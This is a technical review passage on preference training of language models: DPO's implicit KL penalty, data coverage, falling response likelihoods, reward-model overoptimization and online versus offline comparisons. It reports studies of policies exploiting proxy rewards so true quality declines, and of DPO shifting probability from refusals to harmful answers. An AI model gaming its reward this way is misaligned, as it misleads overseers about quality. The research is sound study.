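$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y u\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta + \sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[u\,s]$$

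With fresh responses, the squared term therefore has exactly twice the gradient of the KL divergence to the reference, so it acts as a KL penalty.

If the reference policy wrote the responses instead, the sampling distribution does not change with $\theta$, and the expected term is simply

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tfrac12\rho_\theta^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y)\big]$$

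This is the variance of the log ratio over the reference policy's responses. Variance does not change when every value falls by the same amount, so the term does not penalise a uniform fall. In the second row of the table, both log ratios are $-2.30$, so their variance is zero.

For small changes in the policy, the KL divergence is about half the variance, so the variance is a good substitute. It fails once the policy has moved far. A policy can't make every response rarer, but the responses it makes more common may be so rare under the reference policy that they barely affect the variance. For example, the reference policy might give response D once in a million times. If a new policy gives D 90 percent of the time and makes every other response ten times rarer, its KL divergence from the reference policy is 12.1 nats, while the variance is 0.00026. On stored pairs that do not include D,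 the penalty is exactly zero.

Nguyen and colleagues split the offline gradient into two parts. One pulls the log ratios of the reference policy's responses towards zero. The other lowers the probability of all those responses, preferred or not, and grows stronger as the policy moves away from the reference policy. They conclude that offline training on the squared term moves probability towards responses outside the reference distribution. But if the probabilities of the reference policy's responses have fallen uniformly, the two parts cancel, and the term neither lowers them further nor raises them again.

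The expansion also overstates the penalty at large gaps. The quadratic reaches its minimum at $\beta\rho_\theta = 2$ and returns to 0.693, its value at zero, at $\beta\rho_\theta = 4$. The true DPO loss at that point is 0.018, and it keeps decreasing however wide the gap gets.

### A case with four actions

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a problem that has four actions. The reference policy gives $a_0$, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. They train a policy to imitate the exact solution of the penalised objective, and vary $\beta$ from 1 down to 0.05 so that the policy ends up further from the reference. They then measure the cosine between the gradient of the KL divergence and the gradient of the squared term on the reference policy's samples. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction,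 and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The cosine is high when $\beta$ is large, drops quickly as $\beta$ gets small, and can become negative. If each action has its own adjustable logit (the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability), the cosine at the optimal policy is 0.91 for $\beta = 1$, 0.60 for $\beta = 0.5$, 0.06 for $\beta = 0.2$ and $-0.04$ for $\beta = 0.1$.

The action $a_0$ causes the change of sign. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy chooses $a_1$ 97 percent of the time, and the probability of $a_0$ has fallen from 50 percent to 3 percent. A KL penalty would therefore raise the probability of $a_0$. The squared term lowers it further, because it has fallen less than the average action's, and the variance shrinks if it falls as much as the others. When Nguyen and colleagues added importance weights to the squared term, the cosine stayed high at every $\beta$.

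*Generalized Preference Optimization* gives a similar example with mixtures of Gaussian distributions, in which reducing the squared term doesn't necessarily reduce the KL divergence. These small examples prove that the offline penalty can fail, but they don't show how often it fails in a language model.

### Which responses the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how much of the response space a dataset must cover before offline training has any guarantee. In their main analysis, the reference policy writes the stored responses. Global coverage means that one finite constant $C$ satisfies

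$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \qquad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

The reference policy must produce every response that any policy might produce, and not too rarely. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Song and colleagues prove that a small error in DPO's implicit reward guarantees a near-optimal policy only under global coverage. In that case, DPO's shortfall from the best value of the penalised objective is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the coverage constant and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses.

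Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. They construct a policy whose implicit reward is slightly too low, by the same amount, on the first two. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an error of 0.1, each of the first two gets $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, of the probability it should have, and the third gets the remaining 63 percent of the total probability. The mean squared error is only 0.01, and the error doesn't affect the comparison loss because it cancels within every pair. But the KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity.

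RLHF cannot produce this policy if the reward model's scores are bounded. Its exact solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. If all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the solution is at most $2R'/\beta$ nats from the reference, so coverage of policies within that distance is enough. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexample would apply again with an unbounded reward model, but note that developers routinely clip or normalise scores.

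The practical gap between the methods is narrower than the theorem may suggest. Language models give every text some probability, so $C$ is finite, though it can be extremely large. The theorem also proves only that a bad policy with a low loss exists, not that training will find it. The guarantee for RLHF can also be very loose. With scores between $-5$ and $5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the permitted distance is 100 nats, which is more than enough for the policy to exploit an overrated response.

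In the same paper, Song and colleagues tested the missing penalty more directly by adding a KL term to DPO. They computed the term on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. On a summarisation task, the divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the reference fell from 69 to 49 nats, and its win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44 to 51 percent. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate rose from 42 to 46 percent. Sampling slowed training, which took 18 hours instead of 3 in a separate chat experiment. The method, Hybrid Preference Optimization, still had a lower win rate than online RLHF, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and online RLHF.

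Later theoretical work tries to overcome the reference policy's poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes one method, XPO, a DPO variant that explores with new responses. Its guarantee depends on the best coverage achievable in the problem rather than on the fixed reference policy's coverage.

### The shape of the loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a bound that covers many offline methods at once and allows any policy to have written the responses. Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy that minimises the loss on every possible pair, which they assume exists. A policy whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum then satisfies

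$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}$$

Here $C$ measures how well the data covers the responses of $\pi^\star$, $c$ is the curvature of the loss near its minimum, and $R$ is a limit on the gap between the two log ratios. Coverage of one good policy is a weaker requirement than global coverage. Song and colleagues' counterexample does not apply because the bound assumes that all log probabilities stay within a fixed range. This assumption loosens the bound by the factor $e^R$.

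DPO makes this factor enormous. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter summarisation model with DPO and with IPO, a related method whose squared loss sets a target gap and penalises any excess. At the end of training, the average gap was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. Using these gaps as estimates of $R$ gives an $e^R$ of about $6\times10^{31}$ for DPO and 108 for IPO. The curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. When gaps are as wide as they were under DPO, a low DPO loss guarantees almost nothing about the policy.

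The summaries followed the same pattern. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, DPO and IPO improved at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO maintained its performance. Replacing the reference policy with a uniform one made IPO slightly but consistently worse.

### Why both responses can lose probability

In these runs, the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, slightly under IPO and sharply under DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that, on held-out data, the average log probability of both kinds of response was lower after DPO than before. Both can fall because the loss depends only on the gap between them, but something must also push the preferred response's log probability down.

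A single training step shows how that can happen. With learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step on one pair changes the log probability of the preferred response by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)\,\Big(\|s_w\|^2 - s_w\cdot s_l\Big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the gradients of the two log probabilities. If every response had its own logit, the bracket would equal $1 - \pi_\theta(y_w) + \pi_\theta(y_l)$, which is never negative. In a language model, however, all responses share the same parameters. If $s_l$ points in nearly the same direction as $s_w$ and is longer, the bracket is negative, and the step that pushes the rejected response down takes the preferred one with it.

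Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, measure this similarity with the network's hidden embeddings, the vectors that represent a text inside the model. Their score adds up the embeddings along each response and compares the totals $H_w$ and $H_l$:

$$\text{score} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the network represents the two responses similarly. The score identified the training pairs that contributed most to the fall, but measures based on shared words did not.

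Each of the simplest experiments uses one prompt and one-token responses. The prompt is a statement that the model must agree or disagree with, and the training pair might prefer "No" to "Never". The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every reported setting. In OLMo-1B, "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when it was preferred to "No", but this was harmless because the gains went largely to variants such as lowercase "yes".

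*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that one training step on a single isolated pair usually makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, while barely changing unrelated responses. But responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also become more likely, and the paper suggests that such spillover between many pairs may explain why the preferred responses eventually become less likely.

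*Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that when the two responses in a pair lose probability overall, that probability shifts to responses outside the dataset. A theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) indicates that responses already likely at the start of DPO are especially apt to gain. This can be serious in safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.

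The problem can also occur with fresh data. The analysis by Razin and colleagues applies equally to pairs the model has just written, and two answers from the same model can easily be too similar. Stale data adds a further problem. No stored pair covers the responses that are gaining probability, so no label can reduce their probability again.

A fall in both probabilities can also be a good sign. If neither stored response is very good, a better policy should produce both less often. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, with comparisons among only the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and RLHF made the preferred responses less likely and the unseen best response more likely, because the shared features let them generalize from the comparisons to responses outside the data. In a second simulation, the 500 responses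 had no features in common and the data covered half of them. DPO still moved probability to the uncovered half, although the data gave no way to tell good responses from bad ones there. A falling log probability is therefore a reason to sample from the policy and read the outputs.

### When neither policy wrote the responses

Many DPO datasets contain responses from models other than the policy and the reference policy, as in the Olmo 3 pairs that came from two Qwen models. The squared term then measures the variance of the log ratio over a third distribution. It approximates the KL divergence early in training when the responses come from the reference policy, but can be wrong from the start when they come from other models. If the dataset holds only long essays and the reference policy nearly always writes short answers, the policy can change its short answers a great deal without affecting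 the term.

A second problem is that the difference between two responses' log probabilities under the reference policy may reflect little more than length or style when that policy would hardly ever write either response. This difference, preferred minus rejected, is the $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in $\rho_\theta = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the same difference under the policy being trained. If tokens in both responses average a log probability of $-1$ under the reference policy, and the preferred response is 20 tokens longer, then $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -20$, however good that response is.

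*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair pessimistic when $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, meaning that the reference policy favors the rejected response. DPO's training signal on a pair is proportional to $\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$, which shrinks too early on pessimistic pairs. In the paper's example, $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$. The policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but this factor is already down to 0.12 because the reference policy favored the rejected response even more strongly. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, were pessimistic even under a reference model that had already had preference training.

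Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, uses the reference only where it agrees with the label. It replaces $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss with

$$\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}\}$$

In the example, the signal rises from 0.12 to 0.73. Pairs with a positive $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ are unaffected. Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B models trained from the same SFT checkpoint. The agreement rate below is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0.

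| Method | Agreement rate | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus imitation of preferred responses | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| Hybrid-DPO | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

These figures best isolate the effect of the change. The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO, also includes the effects of a stronger reference model and an extra margin in the loss.

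The explanation is less certain than the improvement. The controlled comparison with DPO used $\beta = 0.01$, which would give the gaps in the example nearly equal signals of 0.495 and 0.502. The change can therefore matter only for pairs with gaps of tens or hundreds. Long responses can produce gaps that large, but those gaps may largely reflect length.

DPO's early fading is also correct under the penalised objective, whose solution keeps a response rare if the reference policy rarely gives it and its reward is only slightly higher. Hybrid-DPO departs from that solution on pessimistic pairs, which makes sense when the reference probabilities carry little information about quality but is risky when the label is wrong and the reference policy is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then amplify the error. Like DPO's loss, the new loss depends on the policy only through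 $\Delta_\theta$, so it still does not change when both responses become ten times rarer.

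## Overoptimization: how proxy reward and true quality come apart

Measuring overoptimization requires judging true quality repeatedly while a policy trains, which is expensive with human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a gold reward model, whose scores were treated as true quality. Many later measurements use the same method.

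### The gold reward model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. A GPT-3 policy generated pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, on a scale where the initial policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

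They optimised against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It requires no training, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates. The second was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without an explicit KL penalty in most runs.

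One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the gold score was high again. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

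### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues fitted one function of $d$ to the gold scores from best-of-n and another to those from reinforcement learning. Setting each function's derivative to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ |
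| Value of $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so the values here are illustrative. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak and falls to 1.16 with 60,000 candidates.

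Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes in the policy.

With larger proxies, true quality declined later and less. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes while $\beta$ fell smoothly, and the peak in the formula is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55. Policy size mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

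More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, and left the gold score after optimisation unchanged. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

An explicit KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues trust this result less than the others because it seemed sensitive to the training settings.

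### The same decline in DPO, IPO and SLiC

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a set margin. For each method and size, they tried seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

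As the KL divergence from the reference policy increased, win rates first rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst, overoptimizing almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO.

In Rafailov and colleagues' runs with a weak KL constraint, the win rate typically peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then fell as the KL divergence grew. That quarter was about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. They evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the exact peak is uncertain. They also ran each setting only once and used 256 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

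The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, like the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. *RePO* (2025) also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates, using a measure of data filtering instead of $d$. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of the decline.

### Ensembles and newer measurements

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single proxy with five, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. Two cautious ways of combining the five scores were to take the lowest and to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Both practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter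 of the labels, while a plain average still overoptimized with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

All these models are small by current standards, but two studies from autumn 2026 extend the measurements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to study the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. They prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, no method can gain more than

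$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the initial policy. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The permitted divergence should grow just as slowly, in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

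In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variance, $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and $M$ itself explained 57 percent. Returns therefore clearly diminish, but the data hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by raising the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

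In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Throughout training, the policy wrote new pairs of stories, a fixed AI judge picked the better story in each pair, and DPO updated the policy on those choices. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter gold model had labelled the judges' training data and also rated the policies.

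By the end of training, the policies had lost an average of 60 Elo points from their peak with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win 59 and 68 percent of the gold model's comparisons with the final version, respectively. These averages somewhat overstate the decline, because the highest of about 47 noisy ratings is likely to be inflated by chance. But one run's drop from 803 to 501 is hard to attribute to chance.

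A judge's accuracy on stored stories poorly predicted how well it trained a policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, yet verdict-only judges trained the policy that peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2 percent accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3 percent.

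True quality also rose and then fell in experiments with newer models, fresh responses and larger gold models, though the exact formula for the curve is less certain. None of these experiments had people judge the optimised responses throughout training.

### How much of the decline is due to staleness?

The same curves could also come from too few comparisons, wrong labels, the selection of overrated responses, or a bias towards length or another surface feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

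Stale responses account for the part of the decline in true quality that extra comparisons of the current policy's responses would remove but the same number of extra comparisons of the old policy's responses would not. By this standard, staleness does not fully explain overoptimization, because best-of-n sampling also overoptimizes, even though the model that generates the candidates never changes.

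Suppose the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy scores all but one in a thousand correctly. These exceptions have a quality of 0, but the proxy scores them above every correctly scored response.

| Number of candidates | Chance that they include a glitch | Expected true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
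| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Quality rises and then collapses, as in the measured curves. More of the old comparisons could fix this proxy, since 90,000 pairs would include about 180 glitches, compared with only about four in 2,000 pairs. New comparisons among the picks would fix it much faster, because most of the picks are glitches when there are 1,000 candidates.

The example depends on the glitch. Gao and colleagues prove that if quality and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, so ordinary selection of errors doesn't turn the gain into a loss. They attribute the actual decline mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, an explanation close to staleness. Their comparison of methods gives some reason to doubt this. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning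 and best-of-n had similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. If changes in the policy that generates the responses caused most of the damage, reinforcement learning should have done worse than best-of-n, which doesn't change the policy.

The results of Coste and colleagues suggest that random error causes much of the overoptimization, at least for small proxies. Their five reward models were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, so taking the lowest score protects against errors that vary between seeds but not against errors that all five share. This almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, with no new comparisons. Without a KL penalty, it only reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves further from the data.

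Overoptimization can occur without label noise, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but noise makes it worse. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, ensembles improved final best-of-n quality over a single proxy by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Length bias can't be the whole cause either. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse.

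Raychev and colleagues always used new responses but kept the judge fixed. Quality still declined, so refreshing only the responses is not enough. But the judge may have failed because it was out of date or because it was never accurate enough.

A more decisive experiment would start from a policy partway through reinforcement learning. Researchers would train five reward models with labels from the same gold model, briefly continue training the policy against each one from the same checkpoint, and compare gold scores at equal KL divergence.

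| Training data for the reward model | Compare with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 old comparisons | | |
| 100,000 old comparisons | 50,000 old | Too little data |
| 50,000 old and 50,000 from the current policy | 100,000 old | Staleness |
| 100,000 old, a quarter of the labels flipped | 100,000 old | Label noise |
| 100,000 old, equal lengths within each pair | 100,000 old | Length bias |

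Researchers could measure selection by comparing each reward model's average error on random responses from the current policy with its average error on the responses it scores highest. Repeating the experiment with larger reward models would show whether the staleness effect shrinks with capacity, as it should if misspecification causes it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization in practice, with diminishing gains, but new feedback usually makes the dataset larger as well as more recent.

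### What a gold reward model misses

A gold reward model can share the proxy's mistakes. If both overrate confident answers, a policy that exploits this will raise both scores, and the experiment will show an improvement. The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by using a gold model based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the policies, judges and gold model all come from the Qwen3 family.

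The gold model can also be out of date. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on human-written Reddit stories, where it agreed with readers' votes 79 percent of the time, but it may not be as accurate on stories by an optimised policy. In one setting, 94 percent of the policy's stories at its peak gold rating began with the same line, which human readers would probably have noticed. Raychev and colleagues also used a different AI judge to compare the best policy from each of the two kinds of judge. It chose the policy trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold model's ranking.

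The method also leaves out, by design, any difference between what evaluators choose and what people want. Gao, posting on a forum as leogao, suggests that this difference may account for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* likewise describes overoptimization as a problem of measurement, not generalisation, because the policy does get better at earning reward while user satisfaction falls behind. If evaluators themselves prefer long, confident answers to correct ones, fresh comparisons from the same evaluators will teach a new reward model the same preference.

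## When fresh comparisons beat stored ones

Online preference training usually produces a better policy than offline training on the same comparisons. The usual online procedure fits a reward model to the stored comparisons, samples new pairs of responses from the current policy, and labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This requires no new human labels, so it is not obvious why it helps. Researchers' explanations differ mainly in how much of the improvement they attribute to the freshness of the responses.

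### Measuring the gap

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four public datasets of summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena votes. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabelled every pair. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these pairs with the IPO loss. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size learned from the pairs and then labelled fresh responses from the policy, which trained on them with the same loss. The gold model judged the results against a strong fixed policy.

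At equal KL divergence from the SFT policy, the online policies generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two datasets. Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, since the online runs used one setting while the offline runs covered a range of learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths.

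Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, kept even more factors constant. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with both online and offline DPO, using the same SFT checkpoint, comparisons and number of updates. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the reward model's highest-scoring summary with its lowest-scoring one. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only part of the dataset. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO on the same comparisons.

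### The same responses in a different order

An online run might do better simply because its policy keeps changing and covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its label from an online run, then trained new policies on the saved pairs. Training on them in the original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting policy receives the same batches. Shuffling the pairs keeps the coverage and labels the same, but the policy no longer trains on pairs sampled from its current version.

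The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the original offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to the online result. Wider coverage alone therefore does not explain most of the gap. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt results, so the responses do not have to come from exactly the current policy.

This experiment isolates timing better than any other comparison of online and offline training, but a random order is a more severe test than ordinary staleness. Later policies train on old responses, as they would with a real archive, and the SFT policy trains on responses from policies that come after it. The results do not show which mismatch does more damage.

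Timing also matters less when the loss only imitates the preferred response in each pair. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with such a loss, shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training, while ordinary offline data still did worse on two of the three datasets. Coverage therefore explained nearly all of the difference. Timing probably matters less here because imitating an old response can only pull the policy back towards it, whereas a contrastive loss such as IPO or DPO can push the policy towards responses that no pair covers.

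Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, also had a considerably smaller gap between shuffled and online training on two of three datasets. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank with size too, but more slowly. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so timing may matter less in current models than the original result suggests.

### How far the policy has to move

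Poor responses in the stored data are another possible cause. To test this, Tang and colleagues used their final online policy to generate both responses in every pair, and the gold model to label them. Training the SFT policy offline on these pairs improved it only slightly, and it remained far worse than the online policy. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT policy worked better. Higher quality or a larger difference between the two responses did not make up for the lack of an SFT response, probably because the SFT policy then learned little from its first updates about the responses it actually gave.

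How much fresh responses help depends on which responses earn high rewards. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this with artificial rewards for response length. In one task, the shortest responses earned the most, but the reference policy rarely wrote them. In another, the reward peaked at 203 tokens, the average length in the dataset. They varied how many responses PPO collected before training on them in batches of 64. With 64 responses, every update used the latest policy's output. With 256, the last of the four updates used responses that were three updates old.

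Fresher responses led to shorter answers in the first task but made no significant difference in the second. In a third version, Tajwar and colleagues cut 95 percent of the responses in the preference data to unusually short lengths, so that the data overlapped little with what the reference policy wrote. Fresher responses then had a much larger advantage, measured by the proxy reward. They also helped two other algorithms in a more realistic test, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on general instructions and a gold reward model replaced human judgment.

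Fresh comparisons matter more the further a policy has to improve. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a perfect scorer picks the better response in each random pair. If the policy learns to imitate the winners, its mean quality rises to 0.56, and more passes over the same pairs cannot raise it further. If the new policy generates the next set of pairs, and training again fits a normal distribution to the winners, the mean reaches 1.03 after the second round and 1.41 after the third. The stored pairs are therefore enough to reach a mean of 0.5, but reaching 1.4 takes two rounds of fresh pairs.

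A contrastive loss can get more out of stored pairs than imitating the preferred responses can, because it also lowers the probability of the rejected ones. Offline DPO clearly beat imitation in the tasks where the best responses were rare, and roughly tied with it when they were common. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the benefits of both fresh sampling and pushing down rejected responses to the direction of the KL divergence. If $\pi^\star$ is the best policy, imitation minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi)$, which is large when the policy misses any good response, so the policy spreads its probability over all of them. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, which is large when the policy gives bad responses, so the policy can settle on a few good ones quickly. Contrastive losses do not minimise this second divergence exactly, but they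 also concentrate probability on responses that are already likely under the policy. DPO on fresh responses, which combines fresh sampling with pushing down rejected responses, did best in both tasks where the policy had to move far.

### Why resampling adds no information

None of this explains how a reward model fitted to the stored comparisons can improve the policy more than the comparisons themselves can. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source, which here is the evaluators' preferences. The policy generates the fresh responses and the reward model labels them, so they contain no information about those preferences that was not already in the stored data.

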